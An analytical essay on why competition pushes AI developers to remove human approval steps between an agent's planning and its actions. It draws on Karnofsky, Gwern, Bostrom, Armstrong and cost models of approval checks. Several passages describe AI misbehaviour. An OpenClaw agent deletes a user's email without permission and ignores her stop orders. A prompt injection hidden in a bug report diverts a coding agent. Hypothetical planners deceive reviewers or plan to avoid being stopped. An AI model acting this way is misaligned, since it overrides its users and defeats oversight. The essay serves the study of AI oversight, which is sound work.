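# Commercial pressure to remove the gap between AI planning and execution

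## What separates an AI that plans from one that acts?

A tool AI recommends actions and leaves a person to carry them out, while an agent AI carries out the actions it chooses. The planning-execution gap is the point between choosing an action and carrying it out when someone or something else can still stop it. The gap is a safeguard because a bad plan does little harm if nobody carries it out. It also takes time, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favor systems without it.

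### Karnofsky's two steps

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. The institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky took to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to assume that any AGI would act on its own.

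Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line in a two-line program. In both, step 1 calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, given data D. In the agent, step 2 executes A. In the tool, step 2 summarizes the calculation for a user: what A is, what else it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well. A request for permission that shows only a single command, without alternatives or likely consequences, therefore doesn't meet his definition of a tool.

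His example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. A self-driving car, Gwern's example, could calculate the same route, but it also turns the wheel. If the planner picks a road that closed this morning, a driver using the map sees the barrier and goes another way, while a passenger in the self-driving car has to notice the problem and intervene while the car is moving.

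Secondary sources disagree about when Karnofsky wrote this essay. A bibliography entry gives May 11, 2012. Gwern gives May 2013, which cannot be right because Karnofsky added an update to the essay in September 2012. He had already developed the idea in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, to which he refers readers.

Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate planning (step 1) from execution (step 2) in nearly all existing software, and concluded that a tool should be the default picture of how AGI would work. A later forum post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, identifies this as a forecast concrete enough to check. Planning and execution are harder to separate in today's agents, which run on language models and rarely compute a complete plan before they start. Such an agent takes an action, reads the result and then chooses the next action. This leaves a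 gap between planning and execution before every action, and somebody has to decide which of those gaps to keep.

Karnofsky anticipated part of this. Critics told him that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that it could have a fixed set of safe actions for this, and that programmers could remove human review of particular steps once experience had shown that they worked as intended. A system administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same shift in ordinary office automation. A script begins by answering a question, and once it answers reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

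### One inbox, five widths of gap

Take a person with several thousand unread messages who wants an AI system to clear them.

With advice only, the system reads the mail and lists 1,800 newsletters that can be deleted and 40 messages that need a reply. The person does all the deleting and writing. With approval of every action, the system does the deleting, but before each deletion it shows an approval prompt and pauses until the person allows or refuses it.

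With plan approval, the person makes one decision instead of many. For example, the system proposes to delete newsletters older than a month, archive the receipts and answer the remaining emails. The person amends and approves the plan, and the system then carries it out without asking again.

A sandbox is an environment in which software limits what an agent can do. For example, a mail server might let the agent read, label, archive and draft emails freely, but block it from sending or permanently deleting anything until the person approves.

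When a person reviews the work only afterwards, the agent does everything and leaves a log, so there is no gap between planning and acting on any individual message. The person can stop the remaining work and restore whatever the mail server has kept, but can't take back a reply that has reached a client.

Engineers have ranked arrangements like these for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of such a scale becoming a basis for regulation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks the autonomy of AI agents by the role left to the user. It holds constant the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United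 States) and varies only the user's role.

A user acting as an operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when called. A collaborator shares the planning, edits the agent's plan directly and can take over any part of the job. A consultant gives preferences and expertise to an agent that leads, and can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

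| Width of the gap | When the person can stop a deletion | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Before it happens, by not doing it | Operator |
| Approval of every action | Before each deletion | Operator |
| Plan approval | Before the first deletion, as part of the plan | Collaborator or consultant |
| Sandbox with approval at its edge | Before any deletion that the limits cover | Approver |
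| Review afterwards | Only by halting the deletions still to come | Observer |

The fit is loose, and the word "approver" misleads. A person who approves every action is closer to an operator, whose agent holds each suggested action until the user agrees. An approver lets most actions proceed without review. Another scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), adds to the confusion by using "consultant" and "collaborator" to describe the AI instead of the person. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried the five roles in the pilot for a survey of developers who use coding agents. Participants found the roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

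Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. If they are right, the gap between planning and acting closes because developers and users choose to close it, for reasons we can examine, and not just because models improve.

### What a gap is supposed to catch

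Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives four reasons why someone might need to block an agent's action. One is an honest mistake about how far the action reaches, such as assuming a mailbox belongs only to the user when a whole team shares it. Another is overeager behavior, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic considers this hard to catch because the reasoning contains nothing hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving.

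Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. An inbox is badly exposed because anyone can write to it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a January 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of one report, telling the agent to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a separate agent, OpenClaw, installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

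Anthropic's remaining reason is a misaligned model, meaning a model that pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. Human approval probably protects least in this case, because the person relies on the model's own description of the plan. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that the summary may leave out the downside that matters to people, or present the suggestion in the most attractive light. Karnofsky replied to such worries that nothing in a tool's two steps gives it a reason to deceive.

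That seems fair for a route planner, but a plan can do harm without deceit if the planner's data do not cover that harm. Another commenter under Karnofsky's essay observed that driving directions are probably fine, whereas people who follow a big, complicated plan without understanding it could do something terrible themselves. Advice-only systems also have this problem. A software limit does somewhat better because it blocks a forbidden deletion whatever the reason, though only if somebody thought to forbid it.

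### Gaps in software and gaps in words

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, set OpenClaw to work on her email. Ahmed (2026) notes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the product's website opens with a promise to clear the user's inbox. Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. On the real inbox it began deleting messages in bulk. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

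Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* repeats Yue's own explanation that the larger volume of mail triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the record of its session to make room for more. An instruction that drops out of the condensed record no longer affects what the model does. Yue believed the agent would wait for her approval before acting, but in practice she could only review its actions afterwards and had to run to an off-switch to stop it. Her stop messages were no more reliable than the original instruction, since both were text that the model might or might not follow.

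If the program connecting the agent to the mail server had held every delete request until a person clicked to approve it, the model's memory would not have mattered. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses examples from coding to make the same distinction between limits that software enforces and instructions that the model must follow. A rule that an agent may read files only inside one project folder is unambiguous, and software can check it at every access. Written guidance, such as the CLAUDE.md file in which users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can put instructions, works only to the extent that the model follows it, and a prompt injection that diverts the agent from its task can also make it ignore the guidance. The paper reviewed 21 agent products up to April 2026 and found user-written policies in 14, approval prompts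 in 15 and configured limits on scope in 16, so most products combine at least two of these.

Software limits are dependable but don't adapt to context. As Wang and colleagues point out, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user works, which no list of forbidden commands can capture. Users also loosen the limits by clicking "always allow", and the products offer no principled way to tighten them again. Some gaps depend on both software and the model's judgment. In the approver arrangement described by Feng and colleagues, the approval button may be ordinary code, but the model decides which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They list the reliability of that decision as an open question.

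### Friction and safety

Friction is the time, effort and interruption that a check imposes on the user, whether or not it prevents harm. Safety here means the harm that the check prevents. People easily confuse the two because an approval prompt feels both irritating and careful.

More friction does not always make an agent safer. If an agent clearing an inbox asks for approval to delete each of 1,800 newsletters, and the person clicks "yes" every time without reading, the prompts add a lot of friction and no safety. If the mail server keeps every deleted message for thirty days, the person can recover almost any wrong deletion in that time, and the safeguard doesn't interrupt them. Keeping deleted messages does nothing about a rash reply to a client, so a prompt before sending one would be worth the few seconds it takes.

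Wang and colleagues chart the main security mechanisms by user burden and security guarantee, and conclude that none combines a low burden with a high guarantee. The positions are qualitative judgments, and one of them looks doubtful. Wang and colleagues credit approval prompts with a strong guarantee because every sensitive action waits for explicit consent, yet they also describe users who have become "OK-button machines". As prompts repeat, people give them less attention. This approval fatigue weakens the guarantee without reducing the burden.

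A developer can sometimes cut friction without giving up much safety. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. None of those properties requires a prompt before every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* likewise treats avoiding interruptions and avoiding harmful actions as separate aims that a product has to balance.

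Competition puts more pressure on developers to improve convenience than safety. Users feel friction at every approval prompt and can compare two products on it in an afternoon, but they can't see the accidents that a working check prevents. When a developer removes a prompt, the gain in convenience is immediate and nearly certain, while the loss of safety could be large or zero, depending on how often the person at the prompt was catching problems.

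## Why would agents outcompete tools?

In his 2016 essay, Gwern argues that an agent is worth more to its users than a tool because nobody has to carry out its suggestions, and that it becomes more intelligent because it can choose what to learn from. He doesn't number his premises, but they fit into eight steps.

The economic half:

1. Users want a result, and advice is only a substitute for it.
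2. As the AI gets faster, the person who reviews or carries out its suggestions becomes the slowest step.
3. As the AI gets better, that person catches fewer of its mistakes and adds more of their own.
4. People differ in what they prefer, so somebody will choose to run the AI without the person.
5. In a market or a war, whoever does this gains an advantage over those who don't.

Users will therefore prefer agents, unless the agents are "considerably worse".

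The learning half:

6. Learning and reasoning are full of choices, such as which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which outside sources to consult.
7. A system that learns to make these choices well gets better results than one whose designers fixed them in advance.
8. The methods that teach a system to act in the world can also teach it to make these choices.

The best agent will therefore be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so. If agents are both faster and more capable, reliance on tool AIs is unstable, because anyone can gain both advantages by switching to an agent.

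### Taking the person out

Gwern illustrates the demand for results with everyday products. Someone searching their photos wants one particular picture, and someone asking for directions would rather arrive without driving. The example of a person with thousands of unread messages fits only partly. That person would rather have 1,800 newsletters deleted than get a list of them to delete. But for the 40 messages that need an answer, many people would prefer a draft, because sending a reply commits them to something.

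Commercial pressure can also favor agents in products where the user still makes every click. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to a system trained with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. The new system took into account how each recommendation would affect what the viewer did later. Viewers could still refuse any single video, but they had no way to see or refuse the sequence. Gwern quotes the project's lead author, who said in a 2019 talk that the change was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

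Gwern's best evidence that human involvement eventually hurts performance is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, left most of the play to the program and won by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The human now mainly prepares the openings.

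Chess is a favorable case for him because the program has all the relevant information and a mistake loses only one game. A person reviewing an AI's plan for their inbox may know that a client is close to leaving, even if no message mentions it. His aviation example is weaker. He notes that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots add safety on balance, but accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevent.

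Competition matters most where one party's speed directly harms another. Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, made this point before Gwern. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) discusses the "oracle AI", a hypothetical general AI that only answers questions. It predicts that the AI's owners would be tempted to let it act, especially in domains with "high stakes, adversarial decision making and a need to act rapidly". Besides high-frequency trading, its main example is weapons. The US military wanted to move from operators "in the loop", who order each potentially lethal action, to operators "on the loop", who supervise and step in when something goes wrong. Some systems that shoot down incoming missiles already gave the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

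Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists reasons why an AI's creators might free it voluntarily, starting with economic benefit and competitive pressure. He calls the result a "race to the bottom of human control", in which companies or states each give their systems more autonomy to get ahead of the others. A forum post, *Thankfully, there have already been some successes in agent-agnostic thinking about AI x-risk*, repeats the phrase.

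These conditions are narrower than Gwern's. A missile battery that waits for its operator may lose to one that doesn't, but a person who clears their inbox ten minutes later than a neighbor is no worse off because the neighbor finished first. For office software, the argument depends on users' impatience and on developers competing for those users. That pressure is real, but it leaves room for a cautious product that some people prefer.

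Sotala and Yampolskiy also point out that a human can remain in the process without really making the decisions. They mention robots that locate snipers and show soldiers where they are. Once the soldiers trust the robot, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and arming the robot would only remove a formality. An official who follows every recommendation of an AI system also has a convenient defense when something goes wrong. In both cases the organization is paying for a person who no longer checks the system's output, which makes the human step easy to cut.

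### Learning by choosing

Gwern's clearest example of the learning half is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. DeepMind first trained it as a tool, to predict the next move in records of human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. Then it played full games against itself, choosing moves and adjusting its choices based on which side won. This took it into positions that appeared nowhere in the human records, and it reached superhuman strength.

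Human games also left gaps that more of the same data would not have filled. Gwern mentions the ladder, a chasing sequence that good players don't continue once it is clearly lost. A program trained only on human games has hardly ever seen a hopeless ladder and can respond badly to one, while a program that plays itself will blunder into ladders and learn what to do.

A learner can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself, as a toy problem shows. Suppose it has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a distance ε. If it receives answers for random points, it needs on the order of 1/ε points. If it can pick the points, it asks about the middle, discards half the line and repeats, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly ten questions instead of a thousand. Gwern takes this scaling from Settles's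 2010 survey of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses its own examples.

Neither case required any power over the outside world. AlphaGo trained on simulated boards, and the learner on the line made queries that a person could have answered. Many of Gwern's other "actions", such as choosing which part of an image to process closely or how fast to adjust a network during training, are even less like deleting an email. A developer can train a program by self-play and then sell it as a tool that displays its best move. The learning half of the argument is therefore a good reason to train systems the way agents are trained, but a much weaker reason to let the finished product act without approval.

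This argument is stronger when useful data can come only from actions in the world. An assistant can learn which replies satisfy clients only if the replies are sent. But a person can approve each reply before it is sent, and a person who rewrites the draft provides a correction that an unattended agent would never get. Gwern himself observes that Google Maps learns from the traffic its own directions produce, because so many drivers follow them. He suggests that commercial use has turned it into a "secret agent". If so, a system can get much of the feedback it needs while people still carry out the actions, though perhaps more slowly.

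The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the learning half of the argument more directly. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on always keeping a human in the loop. But he thinks training a large model to predict fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He describes GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, as an "intelligence forklift", a text predictor that took 99.9 percent of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it useful for conversation. An agent could have similarly specialized parts, with most of its intelligence in one that takes no actions.

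The 99.9 percent figure applies to one generation of models, and it would be lower for a model whose developers train it at length on carrying out tasks. Even if Barak is right, the economic half of the argument still holds. If nearly all the cost lies in the predictor, every company that owns a good tool can cheaply turn it into an agent and sell it.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can choose to take no action except communicating. Its best strategy is therefore at least as good as the tool's, and better where acting helps.

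This is mathematically correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and buyers choose between actual products. OpenClaw could have waited for Summer Yue's approval but deleted her messages without it, so a tool that could only list them would have served her better.

Gwern attaches two conditions to his argument. The agent needs enough data to learn not to act where action doesn't help, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Both conditions are easy to meet in a game that a computer can replay a million times, but hard to meet when the agent has to learn about rare disasters. If an agent has performed some kind of action 3,000 times without an accident, it can rule out only accident rates above about one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. If one such action in 100,000 ruins a client, the agent will probably never encounter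 a case to learn from, and any case it does encounter will already have ruined a client.

The value of an unsupervised agent also depends on what its errors cost. Suppose checking an action takes h dollars of a person's time, a share p of the agent's actions are harmful, the person would catch a share c of those, and each harmful action costs L. Removing the check saves h per action but adds an expected loss of p × c × L, so it saves money overall only if h is larger. If a check costs 50 cents, one action in a thousand is harmful, and the person catches half of those, the break-even point is a mistake that costs $1,000. Wrongly deleting a newsletter costs far less than that, but sending a contract to the wrong company could cost far more.

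An ideal agent would work this out for itself and ask for approval whenever a check was worthwhile. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore supports keeping the gap between planning and execution before actions where a mistake would be serious, rather than removing it everywhere.

Liability matters because a deployer that removes a check may not pay for the resulting accident. If the deployer bears only a tenth of the loss, the break-even loss in the example rises from $1,000 to $10,000, and it will remove every check on mistakes that cost between those amounts, even though society would be better off keeping them. A law that makes the deployer bear the whole loss moves the break-even point back to $1,000. An agent can therefore win in the market while doing worse overall. The proof doesn't account for this because it doesn't specify whose gains and losses count.

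The proof also leaves out other people. Extra options can't hurt someone who is alone with a problem and chooses well, but they can hurt someone who has an opponent. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection to exploit an agent's ability to send email. Customers and auditors can check that a mail server refuses every "send" request, but they have no comparable way to check that an agent will always choose not to send email. A cautious customer may therefore pay extra for a system that can't send email.

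Gwern writes that law, fear of rare disasters, and worry about many systems failing together, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones, may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents, although the pressure will remain. But the essay doesn't define "considerably worse", and he also expects people to accept agents that are inferior in many respects if they are cheaper or faster. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because one can attribute any tool's survival to the law or to the agent not being good enough yet. A fair test would be whether buyers keep a human step in tasks where agents match people in quality and no law requires that step.

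### When the tool is the problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a different doubt about tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted very capable AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one; and sovereigns, which pursue broad goals on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he thought each type could more or less emulate the others. For instance, an oracle can run a mailbox if someone keeps asking it what to click next and then clicks it. On this view, the types differ mainly in how people try to control them, and how they rank in safety is less obvious than it seems.

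Bostrom also doubted that a tool is safe just because it executes nothing. In passages that Gwern quotes, he described software that searches for a plan and also plans how to search well. It might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating the people who could interrupt it. If capable tools need such powerful search inside them, he argued, programmers would do better to build an agent on purpose, because it would be easier to see which criteria determine its output. This argument for agents is based on safety, so it would apply even to a developer with no competitors.

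Stuart Armstrong's argument also works without a market. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines a tool AI that has to find the best plan for some goal using only its controller's energy, money and influence. The controller's most effective resource may well be the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better the plan. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could include copying the software into an agent as one step among many, or getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. The companion post *Tools versus agents* adds that a plan that people would abandon halfway achieves nothing, so a search for effective plans will favor those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

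Readers objected that a tool does what its user asked and then stops. Google Maps, for example, gives directions only to the place the user requested. The reply was that a tool that stops after making a suggestion could still suggest "turn me into an agent". A defender of this argument conceded that it is certain only in a toy example, and that nobody yet knew how far it applied to real systems. That still seems right for the sinister version of the argument, which needs a planner that searches very widely and ranks plans only by whether they work.

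The argument also has an innocent version. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best way to clear an inbox may well be told to connect an AI assistant to the mail account and let it delete things. The advice is honest and probably correct, and a person who follows it has chosen to remove the gap between planning and execution. One reader of Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Software companies would also like to sell people those steps.

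### Could systems that don't act hold their ground?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, replies most directly to the economic argument for agents. Gwern summarizes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the benefits of agency. *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes Drexler's alternative as a collection of AI services, each of which turns inputs into outputs in one domain. In this scenario, a company could buy several services that help with AI research, but human researchers would still apply the results and build the next system. Automating the whole process would be possible in theory, but it would be an odd project that nobody would choose first.

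Bostrom had argued the opposite in *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that the tasks in a modern economy are so varied and change so quickly that nobody could write special software for all of them, so software that can learn new tasks by itself has a great advantage. Companies' intentions, at least, support his view on the automation of research. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers boasted of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. One wrote that they were working hard to automate their own job.

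Drexler's AI services might not preserve the gap between planning and execution even if they outcompeted agents. A spam filter is very narrow software, yet it moves messages out of the inbox without asking anyone. Narrowness limits how much damage a system can do, but it doesn't ensure that a person approves each action. According to the review, Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a self-improving general agent, and he hopes that AI services will help protect the world from it. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

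In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. They argue that such predictions are enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery wouldn't need reinforcement learning agents. This answers the half of Gwern's argument about learning, since the system would still identify the most informative data and people would collect it. However, the proposal is a research plan and includes no measured comparison with an agent.

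The system has three proposed uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions that agents propose and blocking those that are too likely to do harm, and helping researchers build more capable AI more safely. Checking agents' actions presupposes that agents are in use.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could easily turn their non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. They accept that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more agentic and autonomous. The only solution they see to this race is global coordination, which they hope will be easier to reach if people can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

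Steven Byrnes made a similar case years earlier in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, with low confidence and on the assumption that someone could build a safe oracle. If an oracle isn't powerful enough, he wrote, people can ask it how to build a better one. More importantly, he argued, somebody will always be tempted to build a stronger and less safe design, so society has to agree on a stopping point eventually, and oracles offer a convenient one. An outside auditor might be able to verify the rule "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen", whereas a rule about how much autonomy is too much would be vague from the start.

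Sotala replied under the post that a government or company that had profited from every earlier upgrade would insist that the next one still counted as narrow AI, especially if holding back would help a competitor. He added that humans who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. Byrnes also hoped for a technical barrier between an oracle and a free-roaming agent, though he admitted it was probably not very high. The loop Bengio and colleagues describe suggests it is low. In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. His point about auditing still holds, because it depends on what an inspector can check rather than on how capable oracles turn out to be.

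### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who cite Gwern's argument can mean that agents will exist, that they will displace tools, or that no safety check will survive competition, and each claim needs different evidence.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that people will build agents. Barak, Drexler, and Bengio and colleagues all expect it, and products such as OpenClaw are already in use. *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes the effort to build agents to user demand and investor excitement. It cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and similar promotion by Microsoft, Google and xAI. These announcements are good evidence that the companies want to sell agents, but they don't show whether customers have replaced tools with agents.

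Whether agents will displace tools is much less settled. Economists offer limited help so far. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have largely studied AI as a tool that firms bring into production. Displacement may also be hard to see in sales figures, because a customer can switch from a tool to an agent without buying anything new. The same model can suggest a change in one setting and make the change in another. A better measure is the share of actions that an agent takes without asking anyone first, and some figures exist for coding agents.

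Gwern's argument is compatible with some safety checks surviving, and he doesn't claim that none will. The pressure he describes falls on checks that take a person's time at every step, which recoverable deletions and sandboxes don't. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends partly on a system's affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A sandbox narrows that range without making the model less intelligent. Even human checks can move earlier, as they did in advanced chess, where the person's remaining work comes before the game starts. Plan approval similarly has a person review the plan before the agent carries it out.

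Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that such constraints make an AI less useful to its creators, which lowers the chance that everyone will adopt them. An assistant that can't send email is less useful than one that can, so some users will switch that limit off. The commercial pressure to remove a check therefore depends on how much users lose by keeping it. When a check relies on a person, most of that loss is waiting time.

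## What does waiting for a human cost?

How much a human check slows down a job depends on how long the rest of the job takes. Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part used to take, a point the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers that split a job among several processors. In the usual form of Amdahl's law, if a part that takes up a share f of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Removing the part altogether is equivalent to making s infinite, so the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − f) times faster.

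Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes of machine time for a task, and a person spends 10 minutes checking its actions while the agent waits. The task takes 70 minutes. Dropping the checks would make it only 1.17 times faster, and few people would give up a useful safeguard for that. If a new model then does the machine's part ten times faster, the task takes 16 minutes with the checks and 6 without them, so dropping them makes it 2.67 times faster.

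| Machine time | Total with 10 minutes of checks | Share of the total spent on checks | Speed-up from dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 14% | 1.17 times |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 63% | 2.67 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 94% | 17.7 times |

The person still takes ten minutes, which is now most of the wait. This also matters to the developer, because a customer who keeps the checks gets a task done only 4.4 times faster with a model that is ten times faster. No later model can bring that customer's speedup above seven.

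This is the arithmetic behind Gwern's claim that the reviewer eventually becomes the slowest step. It matters most to customers who have more work waiting. A customer who clears only one inbox a day saves the same ten minutes in every row of the table.

A person can offset some of the waiting by running several agents and checking one while the others work. At the original speed, one reviewer can keep seven agents busy. With the faster model, one reviewer can keep fewer than two busy, because each agent needs checking much sooner. At either speed the reviewer gets through six tasks an hour, and only shorter or fewer checks can raise that number.

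Shortening the check relieves much of the pressure to drop it. Suppose plan approval takes two minutes and replaces ten minutes of scattered prompts. The faster agent then finishes in eight minutes, and dropping the check would cut that to six, making it only 1.33 times faster.

These sums apply only when the person is at the keyboard. If an approval prompt appears at midnight and the user answers it at eight, the agent waits eight hours for an answer that takes seconds. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight under an automatic reviewer and has finished work ready for people to review in the morning.

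### 720 interruptions or three

OpenAI has published a rough count of how often its coding agent, Codex, would interrupt its users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the limits of a sandbox and needed no approval. Under the manual setting, each of the other 720 would have stopped the work until the user answered. Under the Auto-review setting, an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

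If we assume that each interruption takes 20 seconds and a programmer's time costs $90 an hour, 720 interruptions take four hours and cost $360, while three take one minute and cost $1.50. The true cost could be higher, because people need time to return to what they were doing, or lower if they click "yes" without reading. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the kind of work and how the user has set up the sandbox.

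The sandbox probably saves more time than the automatic reviewer. Approving all 10,000 actions by hand at 20 seconds each would take almost 56 hours. That is an upper bound, since a sensible product wouldn't ask before an agent reads an ordinary project file. From that starting point, the sandbox would save about 52 hours, and the automatic reviewer would save most of the remaining four. A developer can therefore remove most of the waiting while a person still decides every action that crosses the sandbox boundary. But as the agent's own work gets faster, four hours of prompts become a larger share of the total time.

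Waiting can also reduce safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that the restrictions frustrate users, and that some respond by switching to a mode in which the sandbox enforces no limits. A prompt that leads a user to switch to that mode does more harm than good, even if they would have read it carefully.

Automatic review also adds some delay, and the second model uses computing power. Anthropic says its reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text by which companies meter their models, for each action it checks. In August 2026 the company stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens, but manual review still takes their time. Dropping the charge is a reasonable way to encourage people to use a safeguard, but it also makes manual review less attractive by comparison.

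### When a check pays for itself

In symbols, a check prevents more harm than it costs when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, L the loss from a harmful action, and c the cost of one check. A check breaks even when L = c / (p × d).

The assumed values are the same as before: $0.50 for c, which is 20 seconds at $90 an hour, and one in 1,000 for p. Nobody has measured p for ordinary use, but one in 1,000 is compatible with the Codex snapshot, in which the automatic reviewer refused about 1 percent of the actions at the boundary. If one in ten of those refusals prevented real harm, p would be close to one in 1,000.

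Measured values of d can replace the earlier guess of one half. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and the company's automatic reviewer caught 89 percent.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Break-even loss | Break-even loss if the firm bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13.6% | about $3,700 | about $37,000 |
| Automatic reviewer | 89% | about $560 | about $5,600 |

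Both reviewers cost 50 cents in the table so that only their catch rates differ. An automatic check probably costs much less. At one cent, the break-even loss is about $11, so the check is worthwhile for almost anything a user would mind losing.

On these figures, a person should review an action that could delete a company's customer records, even if the reviewer would notice the danger only about one time in seven.

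Adding a person is harder to justify once an automatic reviewer is in place. If the reviewer has already stopped 89 percent of the harmful actions, only about 11 in 100,000 of the actions that reach the person are harmful. If the person catches 13.6 percent of those, adding the person pays off only if the average harmful action would lose the firm more than about $33,000. That threshold is higher if people also tend to miss the harmful commands that the software misses. A firm could reasonably keep the automatic reviewer and drop most of the prompts for human approval, even if it had no competitors.

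When part of the loss from a mistake falls on other people, a firm drops its weakest checks first. For example, a firm might bear only a tenth of the $20,000 loss if an action went wrong. Having a person check the action would prevent $2.72 of harm on average but save the firm only 27 cents, which is less than the check costs, so the firm would drop it. The firm would keep an automatic reviewer at the same price, because it would save the firm $1.78. For firms that already bear most of the loss, improving the check may prevent more harm than increasing their liability.

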